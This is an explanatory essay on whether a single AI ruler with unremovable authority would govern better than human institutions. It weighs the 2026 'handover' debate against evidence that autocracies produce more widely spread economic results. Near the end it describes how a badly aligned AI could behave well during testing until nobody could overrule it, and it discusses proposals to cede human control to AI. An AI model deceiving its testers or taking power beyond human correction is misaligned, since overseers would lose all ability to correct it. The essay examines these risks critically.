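# Would a single AI ruler outperform human institutions? What the evidence on autocracies shows

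## What it would mean to put one AI in charge

An AI ruler is a single AI system with final authority over a society or the whole world, whose decisions no human body can overturn. No such system exists. Writers on the long-term future of AI have discussed the possibility for decades, and in the autumn of 2026 the heads of the companies that build the most capable models began to argue about it publicly. Supporters expect a very capable and well-meaning AI to govern better than elections, parliaments, courts and markets do. People have long had similar hopes for a wise king, and because kings and dictators have governed most people for most of recorded history, there is a long record to test the idea against.

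### Terms

An AI rules only if nobody can overturn its decisions. A government that lets software draft its budget and assign its hospital beds is not ruled by an AI as long as a minister, a court or the voters can reverse the results. In practice the distinction may be unclear, because officials who can no longer follow the software's reasoning may keep a veto but never dare to use it.

In a handover, humans deliberately give AI authority over humanity's future, rather than AI seizing it. The belief that humanity will or should do this became known as "handoverism" in 2026. In *AI*, a newsletter essay on the word, Parekh (2026) credits the cleanest definition to the essayist Scott Alexander, who wrote *Against Against Handover* in October of that year. Alexander distinguishes handoverism from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if human interests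 suffer. Almost everyone in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI, opposes successionism. Handoverists still put human interests first, and think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best.

An AI is aligned to the degree that it pursues the goals its makers or users intend. Those people are only part of the population, so a perfectly aligned AI could serve a company or a general while everyone else did badly out of it. When advocates of a handover speak of an aligned ruler, they usually also mean that it cares about humanity at large.

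In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) described a broader concept. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. The agency might be a superintelligent machine, but a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic would also qualify. An AI that ruled one country among many would be an AI ruler but not a singleton.

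The closest historical comparison to an AI ruler is an autocracy, a state whose people do not choose their rulers in free and competitive elections. In a personalist autocracy, such as Mobutu's Zaire, power rests with one person, while in an institutionalised autocracy a party, army or legislature constrains the leader. In Mexico, for example, the ruling party rigged or dominated elections for most of the twentieth century but made every president leave after six years. On paper, an AI ruler would be closer to the personalist kind, because it would make the decisions alone and nobody would have the right to block them.

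Political scientists classify regimes in several ways, and their findings depend somewhat on which they pick. Some ask only whether the government won office in an election it could have lost. Others use scales. The Polity project scores countries from −10 to +10 on how they recruit and constrain their executives and how open political competition is, while V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg, pools the judgements of thousands of country experts. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz sort autocracies by whether a party, the military, a royal family or a single leader controls policy and appointments. Many regimes don't fit neatly into one of these categories, and a country can gradually change category under the same leader.

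### The case for an AI ruler

The oldest part of the case for a single ruler is that it could solve coordination problems. When two states distrust each other, each is safer with weapons whatever the other does, so both arm, and both end up poorer and in more danger than if neither had. Promises of restraint don't help because neither side can enforce them. An authority above both states that could detect and punish cheating would make restraint the sensible choice for each, which would end the arms race.

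Bostrom argues that any singleton would be able to solve global coordination problems. It could prevent arms races, including races for weapons nobody has yet invented. He notes that these races are costly even when no war follows. A singleton could also prevent a race to colonise space that would use up resources everyone might have shared, and stop one state or clique from using a decisive technological lead to plunder everybody else. Finally, competition among individuals and groups favours traits that help them survive, whether or not those traits are worth having, and a singleton could change the conditions of competition so that better traits won. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, since human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and beyond.

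All this favours one authority at the top, but not a machine in particular, because a democratic world republic could also enforce a disarmament treaty. An advocate of an AI ruler must also argue that a machine would do the job better than people. Bostrom gives this claim limited support. He warns against assuming that a singleton must have the vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a habit of expanding their own powers. He imagines a superintelligent singleton that enforces a few background conditions and that people hardly notice from day to day, but he claims only that some possible singletons would be like this.

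The claim about competence has become easier to make as the models have improved. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an Axios report, describes the reasoning of people who accept it. They hold that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases and prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical. They point to self-driving cars, arguing that people ought to drive much less when statistics show that the software is safer. Alexander applies similar thinking to government, arguing that the state is a service provider and that a society may automate it like any other.

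This argument has real force, because most people want clean water and honest courts far more than they want to administer them, and few feel they have lost self-government when an algorithm times the traffic lights. But the analogy with self-driving cars is weak in some respects. Everyone agrees on what a car is for, so crashes per mile is a fair measure, whereas much of politics is disagreement about what to measure. The evidence for self-driving cars also comes from many vehicles on many roads, which companies can recall when something goes wrong. A singleton would be the world's only government, so there would be no others to compare it with, and people could not leave it for another as they can with an ordinary service provider.

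Bostrom saw this difficulty in his own proposal. States can turn bad as well, he writes, but if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it: "All the eggs are in one basket." In a divided world, outside pressures can help correct a failing state. A state that adopts a ruinous economic system falls behind its rivals, some of its people emigrate, foreign inventions arrive, and the example of richer neighbours encourages reformers. Other states may even invade. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. A good one might keep a variety of societies within it as insurance against its own failure, but it would also have the power to end that arrangement.

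Some people expect an AI ruler without being enthusiastic about one. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at one of the large labs. He did not prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but he thought superintelligence was unstoppable and could lead to no other outcome. He told her that such rule was still much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. This argument differs from the one about competence because a person can accept it while doubting that the AI would govern well, as long as the alternatives look worse.

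### Alexander's five versions

Teslo, a critic of handover, found it hard to get a concrete account of what it would involve, and considered Alexander's essay a good place to start. Alexander describes five versions. Parekh puts them on a scale that starts with human control as it is today, followed by Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

The first four names borrow from politics and suggest how each version would divide power. Kemal Atatürk ruled the young Turkish republic almost alone while he built institutions to outlast him. The Turkish army later appointed itself guardian of those institutions, deposing elected governments and then withdrawing. A Kemalist AI would similarly hold supreme power for a time, or keep it in reserve, and leave ordinary politics to people. President Claude, named after Anthropic's AI model, would make an AI the chief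 executive. A Parliament of Angels would have several benevolent AIs deliberate together. The "night-watchman state" is a nineteenth-century label for a government that only protects people from violence, theft and fraud, so a Night Watchman AI would keep the peace and let humans arrange the rest.

On Teslo's reading, Alexander himself seems to favour the God version. He proposes that once people have built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned, they should let it choose its own direction and theirs, with a prompt such as "please arrange the world as you see fit". (Another critic, Jack Despain Zhou (2026), quotes the prompt in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* with "universe" instead of "world".) This fits oddly with the idea of alignment, because an aligned AI pursues the goals its makers intend, and here the makers' last intention is to stop having any particular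 goals and leave everything to the AI's own judgement.

God is a single AI ruler. The Night Watchman would be one within its limited role, because an AI that commands all the force in the world has the final say on anything it chooses to treat as a matter of force. It comes close to the barely noticeable enforcer that Bostrom imagined. President Claude would be a single ruler unless courts, a legislature or the next election could overrule or remove it. A Kemalist AI counts as a ruler for as long as nobody can make it give up power. A Parliament of Angels is formally plural, but if its members were all copies of one model, it would be close to a single ruler.

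Teslo questions the God version's assumption that the AI is benevolent, asking how anyone could determine this. The people judging the AI would be much less intelligent than it is, and they could not remove it from power afterwards. Alexander's argument is about what would follow if the AI were benevolent, so a critic can accept the whole argument and still deny that this condition will ever be met.

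### Mill and the good despot

John Stuart Mill addressed an earlier version of this argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He wrote that people had long said despotic monarchy would be the best form of government if one could be sure of a good despot. The usual objection is that nobody can be sure. Mill thought this objection conceded far too much, and he argued that the saying was wrong even if the despot were good.

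Mill observed that a good monarch who ran everything would also have to be all-seeing, with accurate reports from every district and the energy to act on them. He granted all of this for the sake of argument. The result would be one man of "superhuman mental activity" in charge of a "mentally passive people". Mill thought the arrangement itself would make people passive. Apart from a few scholars who enjoy thinking for its own sake, people do not think hard about questions when their thinking can change nothing, and they stop caring about a country for which they have nothing to do. He judged governments partly by how well they managed affairs and partly by how they shaped their people, and he thought a good despotism failed on the second count even if it did very well on the first. In a civilised country he considered it more harmful than a bad despotism, because it did more to weaken the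 people's energies.

Mill considered whether a despot could keep people's minds active by allowing a free press and public debate. He argued that public opinion would sooner or later turn against one of the despot's policies. If the despot always gave way, he would become a constitutional king. If he did not, debate would breed resentment that he would have to satisfy or suppress.

An AI is the first serious candidate for Mill's all-seeing monarch, and some of his worry has reappeared in the current debate. Zhou describes a friend who had never speedrun the game *Pokémon Blue* but set a world record for a computer-assisted run after prompting Claude for a couple of days to optimise it. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the historian Yuval Noah Harari fears people will no longer understand finance, politics or science within twenty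 years. Mill's point about judgement matters in practice because a population that has lost the habit of judging its government cannot tell when a good ruler starts to govern badly.

Still, Mill's argument was about character, and he offered no measurements to support it. Most citizens of large democracies spend very little of their lives governing, and they seem to exercise their minds well enough on their work and their families, which an AI that took over the ministries might leave untouched. Mill's exceptions are a bigger problem for his argument. He accepted temporary dictatorship in extreme emergencies, and he accepted despotism over peoples he considered unready for liberty, a view that fit his thirty-five years of work for the East India Company. An advocate of the God version could argue that all of humanity is unready compared with a superintelligence. Anyone who finds the imperial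 use of the argument repellent has some reason to distrust the new use, because in both cases the would-be ruler is the standard by which others are judged unready.

### The dispute of October to December 2026

In October Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had settled into a "silent consensus" that machines will inevitably displace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this view because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree that it is good. Ball despised the consensus and doubted it because anyone who held it five or ten years ago, on hearing what today's systems can do, would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That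 is decent evidence about the speed of displacement, but hardly any about where it stops. Ball conceded that if companies run by AI start to beat companies run by people, many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go. On November 18 Ball published an adapted version of the remarks, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), on OpenAI's website, with a note that the views were personal and not necessarily the company's.

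Teslo's essay appeared a week before that. She does not claim to know whether a handover will happen, and she does not dismiss its advocates as salesmen. But even the happy version, in which humans live comfortably in a civilisation they no longer direct, looks to her much closer to dystopia. She also estimated how common the advocates' view is. Parekh reports her estimate as 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the labs and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. Others have repeated the figure, but it rests on conversations during her first weeks in San Francisco and is best treated as a well-placed newcomer's impression.

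On November 25, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also cited several remarks by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, including a February statement that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" and a passage in a 2024 essay about one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. An old company slide with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box" had also surfaced in litigation. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often advocated human control in public and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

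Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. According to Castro, Amodei accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with an AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, and wrote that even if a central authority could make decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

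Amodei's distinction fits the February remark fairly well, since a decision can be a matter of life and death without being an act of government. It fits the passage on the economy less well, because deciding who gets what is close to the centre of politics. But Amodei presented that idea as one possibility, and he had also said that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they decide worse. Outside readers disagree about his position. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with everything he knew of Amodei's public statements, and doubted that the slide, which he dates to 2023, had gone through full corporate approval. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and finds other leaders at Anthropic more explicit.

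OpenAI's leaders oppose the position that Axios attributed to Amodei, and Amodei says he opposes it too. Earlier in November, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". On November 30, he and co-founder Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the plan is for the labs to agree on those limits, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Amodei had already accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "human control and agency" for commercial and political positioning while building much the same products as everyone else.

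Nearly all of them are open to Mowshowitz's complaint that every alternative to handover he has seen either leads somewhere worse or would soon fall apart, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. He opposes handover himself, and he thinks most AI companies know how unwelcome it is. He praises the computer scientist Boaz Barak for trying to find an alternative. Barak would use AI to monitor AI, so that trustworthy systems stay ahead and dangerous ones stay below the level at which they could threaten the world. According to Mowshowitz, even this needs a cap on the pace of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. The limits that Altman and Brockman propose would go partway toward not building superintelligent AI, if the labs could agree on them and enforce them.

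His complaint is fair against anyone who rejects an AI ruler and also wants to build superintelligence at full speed, but it leaves open how well the AI would govern. If every alternative seems blocked, people may accept an AI ruler, but they would still want to know how bad it would be before deciding how hard to work on the alternatives.

### Governing well and governing with consent

People who debate AI rule often conflate two claims, though one could be true without the other. The first is that an AI would govern well, meaning that people would be safer, healthier and richer than under their current institutions. The second is that it would have the right to govern them whether or not they agree.

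Teslo's strongest objection is to the second claim. She cannot see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would get to consent to the new regime. Amodei has similarly said publicly that society should never trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. Proof that the AI governed superbly would not answer either objection, because it would still be ruling without people's consent. Consent also looks unlikely at present, since Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the general public.

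If a majority voted for an AI ruler in an honest referendum, the objection would weaken but not disappear. The minority would not have agreed, nor would anyone born later, and a vote that nobody can ever repeat is an odd form of consent. Bostrom thought that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever. Mill held in *On Liberty* that a person cannot validly sell himself into slavery, because freedom does not include the freedom to give up freedom. Defenders of handover can reply that people already bind their descendants through constitutions, debts and borders, and that a child born under a parliament did not choose it. That is true, but the child can grow up and vote to change it.

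Evidence about how rulers perform can help test whether an AI would govern well, but it can't settle whether anyone has a right to rule. A fair test compares the kind of AI ruler people might really build, with any defects its makers failed to find, to human institutions as they really work. Advocates tend to compare an imagined, benevolent AI to actual legislatures, with their lobbyists and late-night deals. Opponents can make the reverse mistake by comparing a flawed AI to an idealized democracy.

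We can judge rule by one AI by its average results, by how much those results might vary, and by the worst case. Variation matters here because autocracies' results vary more than those of democracies. When a country gets a terrible ruler, people can flee to neighbouring countries, and the ruler eventually dies. If one AI ruled the whole world badly, people would have no other country to flee to and perhaps no way to replace it.

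## Autocracies vary more than democracies in their results

### Average growth

Most research on how regimes perform is about economic growth, because estimates of output cover more countries and years than estimates of almost any other result of government. Growth is a narrow measure, and autocracies tend to overstate theirs, but it gives some idea of how people have fared under each kind of regime.

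For decades researchers disagreed about whether democracies or autocracies grow faster on average. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, attributes part of the disagreement to method. Early studies often covered only the more successful autocracies. Many also controlled for schooling and other factors through which democracy may help an economy, and so hid some of its effect.

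Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, counted 122 transitions to democracy and 71 transitions away from it between 1960 and 2010, and studied incomes in 175 countries over the same years. Countries tend to democratise shortly after a slump, which makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. Some of the later growth may be an ordinary recovery, while the low starting point may hide a real gain in income. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore predicted each country's income from its income in the previous four years, with allowances for the country's permanent features and for worldwide ups and downs, and estimated how much democracy added to the prediction:

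y(c,t) = b·D(c,t) + g₁·y(c,t−1) + … + g₄·y(c,t−4) + country effect + year effect + error

Here y is the logarithm of income per head in country c and year t, and D is 1 for a democracy and 0 for any other regime. The estimate of b was 0.00787, so democracy added about 0.8 per cent to income in a given year. Most of that gain carried over into the next year, because the coefficients on past income summed to 0.963. If a country stays democratic, its total gain grows until the amount added each year equals the amount that fades, at b/(1 − 0.963), or about 21 per cent. After 25 years the gain is about 17 per cent. The standard error on the long-run figure is 7 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be between 7 and 35 per cent.

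The method assumes that countries that democratised would otherwise have grown like countries with similar recent incomes that did not. This assumption fails if a reforming elite frees the economy and introduces free elections at the same time. Acemoglu and colleagues checked their result with two other methods. First, they modelled how likely countries were to democratise given their recent incomes, compared those that did with similar ones that did not, and found an income gain of 20 to 25 per cent. Second, they used the fact that democracy spreads in regional waves, so a country may democratise because its neighbours have just done so, for reasons unrelated to its own economic prospects. Transitions of this kind raised income by about 25 per cent. This second method fails if a regional wave also helps the economy directly, for example through trade with reforming neighbours, and they tried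 to rule that out.

Eberhardt (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth: Comment*, showed that the results were sensitive to dropping a few observations. After letting the effect differ between countries and allowing for shocks that hit many countries at once, Eberhardt still found a positive long-run effect, but about half as large.

A gain of 10 to 20 per cent over 25 years comes to 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points a year. That is worthwhile, and it is hard to reconcile with the belief that autocracy is better for growth, but it is much smaller than the differences in growth among autocracies.

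### How far results spread around the average

Variance is the average squared distance of results from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret because it has the same units as the results. If countries grow by 2 per cent a year on average with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, growth of 5 per cent or a decline of 1 per cent is not unusual.

In a 2000 article, the economist Dani Rodrik compared the long-run growth of 93 countries between 1960 and 1989. The standard deviation of growth rates, divided by their mean, was 1.05 for autocracies and 0.54 for democracies. Poor countries are more often autocracies, and their growth might vary more for other reasons, so Rodrik also sorted countries by whether they were more or less democratic than their income and schooling would predict. The gap shrank to 1.02 against 0.61, and then to 0.64 against 0.54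 with further controls for income, schooling and region. Rodrik called authoritarian rule "a riskier gamble" than democracy for the people who live under it.

Almeida and Ferreira (2002), in *Democracy and the variability of economic performance*, found that growth varied more in autocracies than in democracies, both between countries and within single countries over time. The best and worst performers were both more likely to be autocracies. According to an Econlib blog post, *Democracy, Dictatorship, and the Variance of Growth*, they found that the variance of growth was 4.5 times as large in dictatorships as in democracies, which makes the standard deviation about 2.1 times as large.

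Knutsen extended the comparison back to 1789, with data on 184 countries. He found that countries' average growth per decade had a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points among autocracies and 2.1 among democracies. The difference was largest in bad decades. In the worst tenth of each group's decades, democracies grew by at most 0.1 per cent a year, while autocracies shrank by at least 1.6 per cent a year. In one autocratic decade in twenty, income per head fell by about a quarter or more.

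Knutsen found that between 1950 and 2000, average yearly growth in the more autocratic countries ranged from about −2 per cent in the Democratic Republic of Congo to almost 6 per cent in Taiwan. Over fifty years, the Congolese rate cuts income per head by nearly two-thirds, and the Taiwanese rate multiplies it about eighteenfold. In the more democratic countries, growth ranged from about 0.5 per cent in Venezuela to about 5 per cent in Botswana, so none of them was poorer in 2000 than in 1950.

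The newest figures are similar. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) covers only decades between 1960 and 2019 in which a country was autocratic or democratic throughout. The standard deviation of growth was 3.44 percentage points in the autocracies and 1.83 in the democracies, so the variance was about 3.5 times as large in the autocracies. Without the rich countries, the standard deviations were 3.42 and 2.10.

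It is less certain that autocracy causes the extra spread. When Knutsen compared each country only with itself at other times, the estimated effect of democracy on the steadiness of growth fell by half and was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant when he used a finer scale of democracy. Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, found that erratic growth is also associated with poverty, commodity exports, war, weak banking systems and unreliable statistics, most of which are associated with autocracy. Once he controlled for these factors, autocracy no longer reliably predicted erratic growth. Controlling for them may remove some of autocracy's own effect, since autocrats start some of the wars and neglect some of the banks, but the result means that part of the spread would probably remain if these countries became democracies.

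In *Electing for stability*, Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple tried to get around the problem by using a country's exposure to the medieval Church to predict whether it is a democracy today. The economist Jonathan Schulz has argued that the Church's marriage rules broke up strong kin groups and so helped participatory institutions develop. With this method, Millemaci and colleagues found that democracy made output steadier in every decade from the 1960s to the 2010s. The estimates were weaker when rich countries were excluded, and the Church may have shaped economies in other ways. Still, several imperfect methods give similar results, and none of the researchers named here has found that democracies are more erratic.

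*Democracy Versus Dictatorship?* (Sen, Pritchett and colleagues, 2017) identified 314 turning points in the growth of 125 countries between 1950 and 2010 and estimated how much income each country gained or lost in the period that followed. Autocracies had larger collapses than democracies, but not detectably larger booms to make up for them. The highest growth rates do tend to occur in autocracies, but the study measured each boom against the growth expected from the country's income and recent past, and an economy that has just collapsed can be expected to grow quickly for a while.

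The evidence on health and education is mixed. Millemaci and colleagues report that Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu found life expectancy and primary school enrolment to vary more among autocracies than among democracies, as growth does. But Millemaci and colleagues' own index of how far governments serve their citizens' long-term interests suggests that autocracies do worse fairly consistently. It combines six expert ratings, including how equally a country provides basic health care and schooling and whether its spending goes to public goods or to favoured groups. Autocracies mostly scored lower than democracies, and hardly any scored very high. Singapore was the only autocracy among the twenty best performers of the 2010s, and Paraguay was the only democracy among the twenty worst. Some of the ratings, such as whether politicians respect counterarguments, come close to measuring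 democracy itself, but the result held when Millemaci and colleagues kept only the ratings for health, schooling and public goods.

### Why concentrated power should widen the spread

The economist Raaj Sah offered an explanation in 1991, in a passage that Easterly quotes. Sah observed that a highly centralised society may get a leader like Lee Kuan Yew, who presided over Singapore's rise, or one like Idi Amin, who ruined Uganda. Because people are fallible, he expected centralised societies to have "more volatile performances". Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed related ideas in a formal comparison of centralised and decentralised organisations. Rodrik explains the logic as diversification. When many people make decisions on imperfect information, some of their mistakes cancel out, much as gains on one share in a portfolio offset losses on another.

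A little statistics shows how much cancelling to expect. Suppose that n officials each estimate how much grain a province can spare. Each is right on average, but each estimate has variance s², and any two officials' errors have correlation r. A correlation of 0 means that one official's error gives no clue to another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. The sum of the estimates has n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r·s². Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average:

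s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Suppose the typical error s is 3 thousand tonnes, so a ruler who decides alone typically misses by that much. If nine officials make independent errors, r is 0, the variance of their average is 9/9 = 1, and it typically misses by 1 thousand tonnes. If the officials think alike and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance is 9 × (0.9 + 0.1/9) = 8.2, and their average typically misses by about 2.9 thousand tonnes, which is hardly better than the ruler alone.

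Adding more of them would not help much either. As n grows, the second term in the brackets approaches zero and the typical error approaches s√r, which is still above 2.8 when r is 0.9. Statisticians call such mistakes correlated errors, and they are why a cabinet of loyalists who read the same reports and fear the same ruler offers so little protection.

The formula also shows roughly how independent a democracy's decision-makers would need to be to account for the observed gap. If errors of judgement were the only source of spread, and autocrats decided alone, a variance ratio of 4.5 would mean that democracies' results vary about as much as an average of four or five independent judgements. A parliament of 300 would produce that ratio if its members' errors had a correlation of about 0.22. The real figures are bound to be messier, since harvests and oil prices also affect growth, but this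 suggests that even a modest amount of real disagreement can reduce the spread considerably.

Democratic procedures resemble averaging in that an extreme proposal rarely gets through unchanged, but they do not literally average opinions. Voters choose between a few packages, courts strike laws down, and a second chamber may block a bill without proposing another. These procedures share two weaknesses with averaging. They cannot remove a mistake that everyone makes, so a whole parliament may go to war on the same false report. They also dilute the best judgement along with the worst, which people complain about when they say a committee would never have built Singapore.

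Whether dilution is a good trade depends partly on how quickly harm grows with the size of a mistake. A mistake that leaves a province slightly short of grain raises prices, but one that leaves it badly short causes famine. When harm grows much faster than the size of the mistake, avoiding large mistakes improves the average result as well as narrowing the spread.

Rodrik's explanation has less to do with anyone's judgement. Many countries suffered severe economic shocks in the late 1970s. Rodrik found that, among 101 countries, those with greater political freedom in the 1970s lost less growth afterwards. He argues that a shock forces a society to decide who bears the losses, and that elections, parliaments and the rule of law give the losers a peaceful way to contest the decision. Easterly also thinks that the way democracies absorb shocks fits the data better than the idea that autocracies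 simply get very good or very bad leaders. If this is right, an AI ruler that made excellent forecasts might still have trouble when it had to impose losses on people who had no say in them.

### Counting only the successes

Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and, since 1978, China grew remarkably fast under autocratic governments, and people who favour strong rulers usually point to them. But these successes are weak evidence about autocracy unless we also count the autocracies that failed. In a passage that New York University's Development Research Institute reprinted as *Rodrik on The Myth of Authoritarian Growth* (2010), Rodrik writes that for every Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore there are many like Mobutu, who ruled and looted Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, for three decades.

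The same institute's NYU DRI's *Solving the mystery of the benevolent autocrat* takes the reader through the mistake using growth rates from 1960 to 2008. Almost all the biggest successes were autocracies, and anyone who stops there will conclude that autocracy is good for growth. But the worst failures were all autocracies too. Across all the countries together, more democratic ones grew faster, so looking only at the winners reversed the sign of the relationship. (The post concedes that it picked the version of the democracy scale that made this contrast strongest.)

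This can happen even when the two systems are equally good on average. Suppose 100 autocracies and 100 democracies all have expected growth of 2 per cent a year, with the standard deviations that Knutsen found, 3.2 points for autocracies and 2.1 for democracies. If growth follows a bell curve, about eleven autocracies and three democracies will grow faster than 6 per cent. If a magazine profiles those fourteen countries, nearly four in five of its subjects will be autocracies. But about eleven autocracies and three democracies will also shrink by more than 2 per cent a year, and the magazine is less likely to profile them.

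The magazine's readers may confuse the chance that a miracle economy is an autocracy, which is nearly 80 per cent in this example, with the chance that an autocracy becomes a miracle economy, which is only 11 per cent. Somebody choosing a system of government needs the second number. It is still higher than the 3 per cent chance for a democracy, so a person who cared only about miracles, and was willing to live through the disasters, would have some reason to choose autocracy.

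People usually decide whether an autocrat was benevolent after they have seen the results. If they treat success as proof of benevolence, benevolent autocrats succeed by definition, and the label can't help anyone choose a ruler beforehand. This is a problem for defenders of autocracy, who may say that they support only benevolent autocrats and that Mobutu was not one. The NYU DRI post calls this defense a fallacy and leaves readers to work out why.

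Arguments for an AI ruler can go wrong in the same way. Alexander's God version starts from an AI that is already benevolent and fully aligned, which is like judging autocracy by Lee Kuan Yew alone. A fair estimate would also count the AIs that looked benevolent before they gained power but were not.

### One ruler for the whole world

An AI might be so much more capable than any human ruler that these historical comparisons seem irrelevant. Greater ability would probably reduce some kinds of error. In the grain example, an AI with a typical error of 1 thousand tonnes would do as well as nine independent officials together, each with a typical error of 3 thousand. If the officials' errors were correlated, a less accurate AI could match them. A single ruler who is accurate enough can therefore replace a group when the mistakes come from ignorance or poor calculation.

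But some of a ruler's failures come from the ruler's aims, and greater ability does not correct these because it helps the ruler achieve those aims. Suppose that rulers' policies change living standards by 2 per cent a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points that reflects differences in aims. If greater ability doubles the effect of every policy, the average rises to 4 per cent and the standard deviation to 6 points. The chance that people end up worse off stays at about one in four, but their losses are twice as large when it happens. Real effects would not scale so neatly, though the example shows how more capable rulers could be better on average and also more dangerous.

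The number of rulers matters too. The world has nearly two hundred governments, and they mostly fail separately. When Mao's Great Leap Forward brought famine to China, India was not following the same plan. If one AI ruled everyone, results everywhere would depend on how good that one ruler turned out to be.

If each ruler has a 5 per cent chance of being disastrous, about ten of 200 independent countries of equal size will have disastrous rulers, and the chance that all 200 will is practically zero. With one world ruler, there is a 95 per cent chance that nobody suffers a disaster and a 5 per cent chance that everybody does. The expected number of victims is the same in both worlds, so someone who looks only at that number has no reason to prefer many rulers.

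The case for many rulers depends on the chance to recover from a disastrous one. In the divided world, 190 countries are left to help the other ten recover, and a dictator's death gives a country another chance at a better ruler. A disastrous world ruler would face none of the outside pressures that Bostrom had in mind, and if nobody could remove it, there might never be another chance. The losses would then include everything that people might have done in later centuries.

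Countries do not fail entirely independently. The depression of the 1930s spread through much of the world, and so did communism. The formula for correlated errors applies to governments as well as to officials. Giving each country its own AI ruler might not reduce the risk if the rulers were all copies of the same model, or separate models with much the same training, because they might share the same hidden defect. Having two hundred governments would then protect against that defect no better than having one.

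A natural reply is that nobody would pick an AI ruler at random. Autocrats usually inherit power or win it in a struggle, and neither is a good test of whether they will govern well. An AI's makers could choose what to train it for, run it through thousands of simulated crises, examine its inner workings and reject it if they disliked what they found, which no country has ever been able to do with a king. If the testing worked, the AIs that might take power would vary much less than past dictators have.

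Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 candidate AIs would rule disastrously, and that a test catches nine-tenths of them while passing all the good ones. Five bad candidates and 950 good ones pass, so the chance that an approved AI is bad falls from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. A second test that caught nine-tenths of the remaining bad candidates would cut it to about 0.05 per cent. But an equally accurate test that missed the same five would add nothing. Because tests can share errors in this way, a long list of them is reassuring only if they would fail for different reasons.

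The reply also assumes that an AI will behave in power as it did during testing. A badly aligned AI that understood its situation would have good reason to behave well until nobody could overrule it, so the bad candidates that pass may be the most dangerous ones. Even an AI that wasn't trying to deceive anyone would be moving from simulations to a position no AI has held, where it would face problems its testers had not thought of. The testers could first try it in a small town or a single ministry, but they could still overrule it there, so they would learn little about how it behaves when they cannot. They would also have to agree on what a good ruler is, want one for everybody and not only for themselves, and be willing to reject a candidate after spending a fortune on it, perhaps while a rival was about to install its own.

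## How much of an autocracy's record is the ruler's doing

People who credit Lee Kuan Yew with Singapore's growth or blame Mobutu for Zaire's decline assume a ruler effect, meaning that who ruled made a difference, apart from luck and circumstances. Anyone who hopes for a good AI ruler assumes the same. If countries prosper or fail mostly for reasons no ruler controls, even a superb ruler would improve them only a little.

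The assumption is hard to test because rulers do not come and go at random. A slump may bring down one leader, and the next then gets credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that when growth is one percentage point lower, the chance of a change of leader that year is about half a percentage point higher.

### Rulers who died in office

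In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether leaders affect growth by studying those who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the state of the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the changes were larger than chance would explain. They estimated that a difference of one standard deviation in the quality of leaders changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country a third richer after twenty years if it lasted. The effect was significant in autocracies but not in democracies.

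This is the most convincing design in the field, but it depends on a small number of deaths. Easterly and Pennings (2017), in *Shrinking dictators*, point out that only 22 of the leaders were democratic, so Jones and Olken could easily have missed a real effect among them. They also cite a 2013 study by Simon Johnson and colleagues, who repeated the analysis with the same deaths but took the growth estimates from the next release of the same database of national incomes. This time the democratic leaders affected growth and the autocrats did not.

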